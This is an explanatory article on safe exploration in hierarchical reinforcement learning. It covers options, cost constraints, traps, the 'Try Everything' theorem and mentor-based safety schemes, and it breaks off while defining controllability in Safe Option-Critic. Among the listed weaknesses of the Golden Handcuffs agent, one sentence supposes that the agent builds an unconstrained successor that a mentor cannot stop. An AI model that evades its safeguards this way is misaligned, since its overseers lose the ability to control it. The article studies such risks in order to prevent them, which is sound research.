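# Safety in hierarchical reinforcement learning: must an agent experience risky options to learn to avoid them?

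## How options work and how an agent learns that one is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings more reward over time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions into levels. The agent picks an option at the upper level and carries it out step by step at the lower level. An option is a behaviour that lasts many steps, such as opening a door or driving to the next junction.

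An option can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another, and an agent that learns only from its own experience finds out which situations are dangerous by having accidents in them. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is much less acceptable for a car or a robot that works among people. So it matters how much harm this kind of learning requires, and whether good design can reduce it, perhaps to zero.

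### States, policies and options

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

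V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts 39% as much as the first.

In a plain MDP, every action lasts one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added options, which can last many steps. An option has three parts: a starting set of states in which it may begin, an internal policy that picks each step while it runs, and an ending rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state the agent reaches. For example, an "open the door" option can start only where there is a door, its internal policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A primitive action, the smallest choice the agent can make, can be treated as an option that always ends after one step. A policy over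 options picks the next option whenever the last one ends.

Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, in which choices take varying amounts of time. Methods that mathematicians had already developed for planning and learning in such processes therefore apply to options. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

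In the 1999 experiments, the researchers wrote most of the options by hand. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn them instead. The designer fixes only the number of options. The agent then adjusts the options' internal policies, their ending rules and the policy over options together to increase reward. An option becomes more likely to end where the agent expects less from continuing it than from choosing again, and less likely to end where it expects more. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on this design, as does *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), which adds a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

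The option-critic lets every option start in every state, as most methods for discovering options do. Bacon and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work. It matters for safety because a designer would naturally prevent an option from starting on ice by limiting the set of states where it can start, and an architecture without starting sets doesn't allow that restriction.

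### A bridge, a road and some ice

Suppose a delivery robot must cross a river and has two options. "Cross the bridge" takes five steps and earns a reward of 10 if the robot arrives, but an accident ends the trip with a reward of −100. "Take the road" earns 5 and is always safe. On a dry day the bridge is safe too, so the robot should cross it. On ice, each step is safe with probability 0.9.

The crossing is safe only if all five steps are, which happens with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) define an option's safety in the same way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. They multiply the safety probabilities of the steps along each possible run of the option, then average over the runs. Multiplying assumes that, given the path, steps fail independently. Without discounting, the expected value of crossing on ice is 0.59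 × 10 + 0.41 × (−100), or about −35. To beat the road, the whole crossing would have to be safe with probability above 0.95, which would require each step to be safe about 99 times in 100.

The robot therefore has to judge a state-option pair, which is an option together with the state in which it starts. "Cross" on a dry day is the best pair in the example and "cross" on ice is the worst. The robot can judge the same option differently in two states only if its description of the state distinguishes them. If it has no ice sensor and one day in ten is icy, crossing averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−35), or about 5.5, which is better than taking the road. A robot that learned perfectly from experience would therefore cross every day and have an accident about one day in 24.

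### How the estimate moves

The robot does not start with these numbers. For each pair it keeps an estimate Q(s,o), the reward it expects if it starts option o in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Each time an option ends, it corrects the estimate. Sutton and colleagues give the rule, which they took over from earlier work on semi-Markov processes:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o) ]

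Here r is the reward the robot collected while the option ran, k is the number of steps the option took, and s′ is the state in which it ended. The term γᵏ max Q(s′,o′), where the maximum is over the options o′ that can start in s′, is the robot's current estimate of future reward from s′, discounted for the k steps that have passed. Adding r gives a new estimate of the option's value. The temporal-difference (TD) error is this new estimate minus the old one. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error that is added to the old estimate.

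Suppose a robot has learned on dry days that crossing is worth 10 and starts with the same estimate for crossing on ice. The trip ends at the far bank, so the term for future reward is zero. A safe crossing on ice earns the expected 10 and leaves the estimate unchanged. With α set to 1/8, as in several of Sutton and colleagues' tests, an accident lowers the estimate to 10 + ⅛ × (−100 − 10) = −3.75. This is below the estimate of 5 for the road, so the robot now prefers the road.

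The agent needed an accident to learn that the option was dangerous, and one was enough. Each safe crossing before then had confirmed its wrong estimate. On average, the accident comes on the second or third attempt.

The accidents continue if the robot keeps exploring, which means trying options that look worse in case they turn out to be better. The simplest way to explore is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent usually takes the option with the highest estimate but picks at random with probability ε. Sutton and colleagues used ε = 0.1. With two options, long after the robot has learned which is better, it still crosses the icy bridge on one icy trip in 20 and has an accident on about one icy trip in 49.

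If the robot started with a pessimistic estimate of −50 for every untried crossing, it would avoid the icy bridge but also the dry one. Trips by road would never correct the mistake about the dry bridge, because they yield no evidence about it. Liaw and Plaut (2025) formalize this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*, using a model in which the agent may always abstain. Abstaining is safe, but it tells the agent nothing about what acting would have brought. Their central question is "how does one learn which actions are catastrophic without trying those actions directly?"

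Through ordinary trial and error, the robot gets no evidence that crossing on ice is harmful until harm has occurred. To learn this beforehand, it needs evidence from another source, such as a resemblance to places it already knows, a rule, a warning, or a record of someone else's accident.

### Cost, limits and traps

In the example so far an accident is just a very bad reward, and somebody had to choose the figure of −100. The alternative is to count harm separately. A constrained MDP adds a second signal, the cost c, and a limit d. The agent's task is then to

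maximise E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ d

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost under the limit. The idea began outside safety research. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, according to its publisher Routledge, treats a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained learning the main formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and recent methods such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from it.

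The limit d determines how often the robot may have an accident. Suppose a failed crossing now has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. Crossing on ice then has an expected cost of 0.41 and an expected reward of 5.9, which is better than the road, so without a limit the robot would cross. With a limit of 0.1 per icy trip, the best policy crosses on 24% of icy trips and takes the road on the others. The robot stays within this limit even though one icy trip in ten ends in an accident.

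Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to this. They argue that a positive limit makes sense for wear or battery use, but not where any cost means a catastrophe. Most earlier work allows some cost even then, and a limit of 25 is common in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit to zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent incurs no cost with probability one. This gives the right answer in the bridge example, since only d = 0 closes the bridge completely on icy days.

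It still doesn't specify when the limit has to hold. Wagner and colleagues require only the finished policy to meet the limit, and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an earlier suite of test environments, is meant to measure progress towards the stricter goal of agents that respect constraints during training. OpenAI's example is a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

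Two robots can do equally well by one standard and very differently by the other. If one gives up the icy bridge after a single accident and the other after fifty, a test of their finished policies would find no difference. The difference shows up only in cumulative violations, the count of every violation from the start of training, which Ascari and colleagues track alongside reward. How much this count matters depends on where training happens. Ray and colleagues expected it to matter more over time because they thought the difficulty of simulating the real world, especially contact with humans, would push training out of the simulator.

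Accidents also differ in whether the agent can recover from them. A robot that loses 100 can earn it back with twenty trips by road, but one that slides into the river can't. The river is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects. When the agent enters a trap, the term for future reward in its update drops to zero permanently. If the robot earns 5 per trip and discounts by 0.99 from one trip to the next, that future was worth 500. The robot also can't use what it learns from the slide, because it will make no more trips.

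Liaw and Plaut point out that most theory rules out traps by assuming either that the environment resets after each episode (one complete attempt at the task) or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Many simulated experiments have the reset built in. In the grid city that Ascari and colleagues use, a violation ends the episode and the agent begins the next one from its usual starting cell. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that without these assumptions, no agent can guarantee high reward unless some other assumption replaces them.

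### What changes when the choices are options

A robot that chose every step separately would face all of these problems too. Options change how much a robot has to learn and what it can learn from each accident.

The clearest benefit of options is that the agent has less to learn. In their overview of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that options may reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions. A robot with four possible moves at each of five positions on the bridge must learn twenty values for icy days, while a robot with the option "cross the bridge" must learn only one.

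After an accident, the option-level update also immediately lowers the estimate for the decision to cross. In the simplest form of step-by-step learning, an accident on the fifth step lowers the estimate for that step alone, and the robot needs more crossings before the estimate for entering the bridge falls. Sutton and colleagues showed the same advantage of options in a planning test on a grid of four rooms, with eight options that each led to a doorway. With single-step actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep of the calculation. With the doorway options, they covered all four rooms in two sweeps. In the learning trials, agents with options also reached the goal much sooner, even on the first attempt. If every crossing carries a risk, learning from fewer crossings should mean fewer accidents, but the rooms contained no hazards, so the experiments did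 not test this.

But an option also commits the robot to a series of actions. An exploratory step onto the ice carries a risk of 0.1, after which the robot can think again, while an exploratory crossing carries a risk of 0.41. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves a lot of learning but may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Reward alone does not encourage this commitment. Bacon and colleagues found that options learned only for reward tend to get shorter, since primitive actions are in theory enough for any task, and they had to add a small term to keep the options long.

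The agent need not see every option through. Sutton and colleagues proved that if it breaks off whenever a fresh choice has the higher value, it does at least as well as before. In a navigation task this cut the journey from 600 steps to 474, where the best possible route in single steps took 425. On the icy bridge, suppose that the way back is as slippery as the way forward:

| Steps already taken | Value of going on | Value of turning back and taking the road |
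| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −28 | −5.5 |
| 2 | −20 | −15 |
| 3 | −11 | −23 |

The robot should turn back after one or two steps and continue after three, but it needs correct value estimates to do so. If its estimate for the crossing is still 10, it has no reason to turn back.

The option-level update also ignores what happened along the way. It uses the total reward and the number of steps, so the robot learns that the crossing failed but not where. A bridge with four sound planks and one rotten plank that gives way 41 times in 100 has the same average result as five icy steps. The robot should step over the rotten plank but stay off the icy bridge altogether.

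Sutton and colleagues' answer is to look inside the option. Their intra-option learning makes a correction after every primitive action:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α [ r + γU(s′,o) − Q(s,o) ]

U(s′,o) is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still running. The ending rule stops the option with probability β(s′), and the agent then takes the best option available; otherwise the option continues. So U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′,o) + β(s′) max Q(s′,o′). A full crossing now produces five corrections, each for a particular place on the bridge, whereas the option-level rule produces one.

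The same correction applies to every option that would have chosen the action the agent just took, including options it has never selected. In one of the rooms tests, the agent moved at random, one cell at a time, and its estimates for the doorway options still approached the correct values. The robot could likewise learn about "cross the bridge" from shorter trips onto the ice. One step out and one step back still carries a risk of 0.19, though that is less than half the risk of a crossing. The proof that intra-option learning reaches the correct values also assumes that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. The robot can therefore learn that crossing is dangerous without ever choosing to cross, but only if its other choices take it onto the ice.

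## What theory says about learning of a danger without meeting it

If a robot can learn about ice only by going onto it, the rarer accidents are, the more tries it needs to discover the danger. Suppose a state-option pair causes an accident with probability p on each try, independently of the other tries. The first accident then comes, on average, on try number 1/p. This is why the robot learned so quickly about the icy bridge, where p = 0.41. For a pair with p = 0.001, the first accident comes on average on the thousandth try.

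Showing that a pair is safe takes longer. The chance of n tries in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 0.001 falls to 5% after about 3,000 tries. So after 3,000 tries without an accident, the robot can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. For any other limit, the number of tries it needs is about 3 divided by the limit. Even if the true p is 0.0005, half the 0.001 limit, the robot gets through 3,000 tries without an accident only 22% of the time. If it has one accident, it needs about 4,700 tries in all, with no second accident, to reach the same confidence.

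This is worst for harms that are rare and severe. Suppose that on damp days the crossing fails one time in 1,000, and that an accident now has a reward of −10,000. The expected reward for crossing is then 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10,000, or just below zero, so the robot should take the road, which has a reward of 5. But every safe crossing earns the full 10, and a robot that learns by trial will make about a thousand crossings on average before it has any reason to stop. If accidents were ten times rarer, it would need about ten times as many crossings to learn this, and learning would still require an accident.

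The robot also has to repeat these tries for every pair of option and situation. Ten options in fifty kinds of situation make 500 pairs, and 3,000 tries of each come to 1.5 million. Testing whole options still takes fewer tries than testing single steps. To show that a five-step crossing fails less than once in 1,000 by testing each step separately, the robot would have to show that each step fails less than once in 5,000, which takes 15,000 tries at each of the five places. It can show the same thing with 3,000 harmless crossings of the whole bridge.

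All of this assumes that the robot learns nothing about one bridge from safely crossing another, and that its only sign of danger is an accident.

### Traps and the need to try everything

An agent cannot recover from a trap, so it must avoid even one such accident. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a case in which no learning rule can guarantee this. In one world, action a earns 1 every time, and action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart before it acts, so any rule it follows will do badly in at least one of them.

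That rules out a general promise to stay out of traps. A weaker promise is that the agent will eventually act as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with this guarantee, which goes by the name of strong asymptotic optimality. Write h for everything the agent has done and seen so far, V*(h) for the highest value that any policy could reach from there, and Vᵖ(h) for the value of the agent's own policy. In every computable environment, with probability one, the guarantee requires

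V*(h) − Vᵖ(h) → 0 as time goes on

A computable environment is any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It can have hidden states, rules that change over time, and no resets. The comparison starts from the agent's present position, so a robot at the bottom of the river satisfies the condition whatever it does, because no policy could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent has even this guarantee, then for any event, either the event happens or there comes a time after which the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it, even with some small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to bring about its destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to come to harm, and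 losing all of them would mean losing most of what it can do.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven. An agent that found such a course of action could stop exploring.

The core of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". It states that, from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must infinitely often carry out any deterministic behaviour that a program could specify, for any number of steps m. Suppose the agent gives up the icy bridge for good after the hundredth crossing, and consider a second world that is identical to the real one except that the next crossing brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never crosses again, everything it sees fits both worlds. In the second world the best policy is to cross and has value 1, while the agent's value stays below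 1 because the real world offers no such reward, and the gap never closes. The second world is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it, and the agent has failed to meet that guarantee. To meet it in every world, the agent must cross again, and the same reasoning then applies to the crossing after that.

The theorem follows because if a behaviour destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving N tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

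The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, so an agent could do useful work for a long time first. The guarantee also covers an extremely broad range of worlds, including ones in which the laws of physics change tomorrow. A designer who can rule those out doesn't need an agent that checks for them, but the agent would still face ordinary uncertainty about ice, rotten planks and other people's behaviour. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

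A more serious objection is that a sensible agent would not seek this guarantee. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible world (its prior), updates these probabilities with evidence, and follows the policy with the highest average value. It can leave a remote possibility untested. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives a 50% chance that this moment never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, trying the uncertain action immediately is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the first action. If the uncertain action still earns nothing at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the moment never comes at 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. The theorem does not apply to such an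 agent, and Cohen and colleagues call its behaviour reasonable.

However, the agent's safety now depends on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that applies Bayesian reasoning to all computable worlds, may avoid traps or steer into them depending on its prior. A robot that starts out believing that ice is probably harmless will cross it. A prior that is too pessimistic will keep the robot off the dry bridge, just as pessimistic starting estimates did. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem "Bayesian paranoia".

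*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents in simulated worlds that may or may not contain a trap. The ordinary Bayesian agents assign a probability to the trap, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and prepares for the worse case. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent lost substantially more reward than the others. So the destruction theorem need not apply to a Bayesian agent, but the agent needs a prior that is roughly right about the danger, and its designer needs a source for that prior.

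### Exploring only where return is possible

An agent can explore a good deal without trying everything. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that it should go only where it can still get home. They call a policy δ-safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random time, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible. Someone learning to fly a model helicopter follows roughly this rule, at first staying low enough to cut the power and still land safely.

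The return policy has to be a single policy that the agent could actually follow. Suppose the robot is sure that either the left or the right path leads back and that the other is a trap, but has no idea which is which. Any single policy it follows has only an even chance of getting it back.

Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that safety is a property of whole policies. In one of their small examples, a policy that is safe at the 0.8 level and a policy that always ends in a dead end begin with the same action in the same state. That action can't be correctly labeled "safe" or "unsafe", because the risk depends on what the agent does next and how often. The same is true of state-option pairs. A single river crossing with a one-in-a-thousand chance of no return may be acceptable, but a policy that repeats it 10,000 times will almost certainly leave the agent unable to return.

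Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known one. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this with 3SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". They turned the puzzle into a map in which each condition is a stage on the way home. Each stage has three passages, one for each part of its condition, and a passage is open only if its part holds. The agent doesn't know which variables are true. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one assignment opens a passage at every stage, so deciding whether the trip could be safe also solves the puzzle.

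A practical way to check that a policy is δ-safe is to use a stricter test that a computer can run quickly. The test replaces the many possible worlds with one average world and subtracts a penalty wherever they disagree. The resulting estimate never overstates the chance of return, so any policy that passes is δ-safe, though some safe policies fail. In the simple grid worlds tested, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

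They tried the method on a simulated rover with real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed:

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed (entropy) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

With no requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned nothing more. Caution therefore increased learning here, and even under the most cautious setting in the table, the rover learned more than twice as much. But at a required chance of 1, it could not explore at all.

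The guarantee of return holds only if the agent's beliefs about the terrain are sound. An agent that is confidently wrong about a slope may plan a route home that it can't follow. Being able to return also doesn't rule out other harms. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian can usually still drive home, so the method needs a separate constraint against that harm.

### What similar states reveal

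An agent can learn about a place it has never visited if nearby places resemble it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm, SafeMDP, on this idea. Its main assumptions are:

- The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe, and can move between any two of them without leaving the set.
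- It knows where each action leads, without any randomness.
- Each state has a safety value, which the agent can measure with some noise and which must stay above a threshold h.
- The safety value changes gradually. Between two states at distance d it differs by at most L × d, for a known number L.

The agent models the safety value as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that takes scattered measurements and gives an estimate with an error margin for every other point. Let l(s′) be the lower end of the margin at a state s′ that the agent already counts as safe. It may add a new state s to the safe set if

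l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the robot measures the grip of the road surface as 0.8, give or take 0.1, and needs at least 0.5. If grip can fall by at most 0.05 per metre, the next (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.05 = 4 metres are safe. The robot drives part of the way, measures again and extends the safe area. Before entering a new state, it checks that it can reach the state safely and get back. It goes to the state it is least certain about among the safe states that might help to extend the area.

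Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and still maps the whole region it can safely reach, up to a small tolerance, after a finite number of measurements. The agent can therefore learn about danger without being harmed. This is possible because the safety value varies by degree, so the robot can detect its grip falling from 0.8 to 0.6 and turn back. An agent that observes only whether an accident has happened gets no such warning.

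In a simulation on a 120 m by 70 m patch of Mars, a rover had to avoid steep slopes and a crater it could not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe move. A version that did not check whether it could return soon got stuck, and random exploration led to an unsafe move. The simulation was a somewhat loose test of the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the model to the terrain and used error margins of about 1.4 standard deviations, which are narrower than the proof requires. They partly compensated by setting the slope limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30.

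The guarantee fails when safety changes abruptly. A patch of black ice or one rotten plank breaks the assumed limit, L, on how fast safety changes between neighbouring states, so the robot classes the hazard as safe and drives onto it. Setting L too small has the same effect, while setting it too large keeps the robot near its starting point. Even when every assumption holds, the robot never reaches a safe area on the far side of a dangerous strip. Later work relies on the same assumptions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves safety for one expansion of the safe set at a time, assuming a safe starting set, a limit on how fast safety changes, and error margins that hold throughout.

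Liaw and Plaut also assume similarity in their model of abstention. In each round, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or runs an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 and whose possible loss is unlimited. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually with distance from them.

An agent that always runs the policy in the first round, whatever it sees, can provably have an infinite expected loss. This happens when losses grow with distance from the familiar and very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. If every situation is far from the familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero, because the same observations fit both a world where acting is always good and one where it is disastrous.

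Between these extremes, their cautious algorithm works. It runs the policy only within a trusted distance of familiar situations, and only where earlier results have not already shown it to be harmful. If situations come at random from a fixed distribution, the average shortfall goes to zero. The agent still makes mistakes inside the trusted region, but their size is limited. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it is most useful when there are few.

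### What a mentor can supply

An agent can learn from a mentor about places that resemble nothing it has seen. In Kosoy's model, the agent either acts or lets a mentor take the next action and watches. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap and that, in every state, it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The mentor can otherwise perform quite poorly.

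The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the mentor would behave in it, and drops those that become very improbable. From time to time it picks one from the list at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that world. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise the agent hands control to the mentor.

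Kosoy proved upper limits on the agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) and on how often it hands over to the mentor. If the agent plans over a horizon 16 times as long, the limit on regret grows only 8 times and the limit on handovers about doubles. Over long horizons the agent therefore does nearly as well as possible and seldom needs help. The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. If the mentor sometimes drives into the river, the agent can learn to treat that as approved.

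Real robots rarely see exactly the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and reuse the answers in similar situations. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The agent never observes the probabilities and can only ask the mentor what to do. Their local generalization assumption is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

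The first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so asking about one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the danger adds up. With a million decisions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, still has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

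The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not fatal. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever it has not seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar situation. As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both go to zero.

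The share of decisions on which the agent asks its mentor for help can fall very slowly. If one number describes each situation, the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), where T is the number of decisions. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, that means 100,000 questions in a million decisions. With ten numbers, the exponent is 41/42 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. If local generalization fails completely, so that any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal, the agent must never make a mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that this is impossible even for simple families of policies.

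Earlier work left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, under similar assumptions. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world and never gets a reset. Over time, its average reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, and the rate at which it asks for help goes to zero. The mentor's reward is measured along the mentor's own path, so an agent that falls into a trap early cannot count as successful afterwards. However, because the standard is the mentor's performance, the guarantee is weak if the mentor is careless.

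### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent uses a mentor without needing a measure of similarity. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it lets a mentor choose the next action. It also lets a mentor act for short periods at random times, less often as time goes on, to learn from what the mentor does.

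With L at one million, a chance of about two in a million of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover. The agent cannot put the probability below that just after something new has happened, because its prior covers all computable worlds, including those in which the new event brings −L forever, and nothing it has observed so far can rule those worlds out.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps (all but around 10,000 of the first million, again ignoring constants). They also proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never triggers a simple event before a mentor has. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra bit in that program doubles the L required. The limit on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so protection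 against more complicated dangers can require more handovers.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several weaknesses. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its predictions draw on every possible program. The agent avoids harmless as well as harmful novelty, so it may never achieve anything its mentors could not. Once a mentor has caused a bad event, the guarantee no longer covers the agent's first repetition of it. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

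### Is there such a mentor?

All these results depend on the mentor for safety, and assuming that a mentor avoids every catastrophe is demanding. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy concedes that the paper's assumption about the mentor is "still unrealistically strong". The counting argument also applies to mentors. Someone would have to watch three million harmless decisions to show by trial alone that a mentor causes a catastrophe in fewer than one decision in a million.

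The assumption is less demanding than it looks in one respect, because the mentor has to act safely but does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet be unable to see the danger if someone else proposed it. An overseer who has to approve or block the agent's plans does need to recognise the danger in a proposed plan.

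The assumption of a safe mentor is stronger than it looks, because a mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe after taking over from the agent. A careful driver who would never have gone onto an icy bridge, for example, has no practice at getting off one. The formal results exclude this problem by assuming that the mentor acts safely from any state in which it takes over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is safe almost all the time, it may be better to avoid the application altogether.

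### From single actions to options

The destruction theorem applies to options almost unchanged. The "Try Everything" lemma concerns behaviours that run for m steps from a recognisable situation, which is close to the definition of an option. A designer can avoid the lemma's conclusion by giving the agent a fixed set of options and no primitive actions. Such an agent cannot try everything, but it also loses the guarantee of finding the best behaviour. If it must still find the best use of its options in every computable world, the same argument applies to sequences of options, and the agent is safe only if no sequence of those options can destroy it.

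Moldovan and Abbeel's definition applies to whole policies, so it also covers options, but a recall can come in the middle of an option. A robot jumping across a gap cannot stop halfway, so its designer must either let the recall wait until the option ends or rule out the jump. Liaw and Plaut's agent chooses between doing nothing and running a complete policy, so their result is already about when to start a single option.

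SafeMDP certifies single states and, with a small change to the model, single actions. Because it assumes the agent knows where each action leads, the agent could trace an option in advance and start it only if every state along the way is in the safe set and the agent can return safely from the last one. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to compare starting points, and small differences between them can grow while the option runs. If each step can double the distance between two paths, a five-step option can multiply it by 32. The 4 metres the robot could count on in the grip example would then shrink to about 12 centimetres.

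Kosoy's proof and both mentor proofs by Plaut and colleagues are about single actions. An agent could treat each option as one action and ask the mentor which option to start. It would have fewer decisions to ask about, but the similarity assumption would have to hold for complete runs of an option, and the agent could not ask for help during the option. The Golden Handcuffs agent has the same limitation because its guarantee depends on a check before every action. If it checked only between options, a robot that met its first ice on the third plank would finish the crossing before a mentor could take over.

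## Simulations in which options learn to avoid unpredictable or costly outcomes

An agent with no mentor and no map of safe places has to judge options by its own results. Ordinary learning reduces these results to one average for each state-option pair, so it gives the same value to a route that always earns 5 and a route that earns 105 or −95 with equal chance. *Safe Option-Critic*, which Jain and colleagues published in 2018 and revised for a journal in 2021, adds a penalty for unpredictable outcomes to the option-critic, so that the options themselves learn to avoid them.

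### Controllability

The method measures unpredictability with the TD error, δ. If a step always turns out as the agent expects, δ is zero every time. If the results vary, δ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) shows by how much. Jain and colleagues define the controllability of a state-option pair as the negative of this variance:

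C(s,o) = −Var[δ] = −E[δ²]

The second equality holds only once the agent's estimates have settled, because δ then averages zero. The agent's goal is to maximise

J = E[ Q(s₀,o₀) + ψC(s₀,o₀) ]

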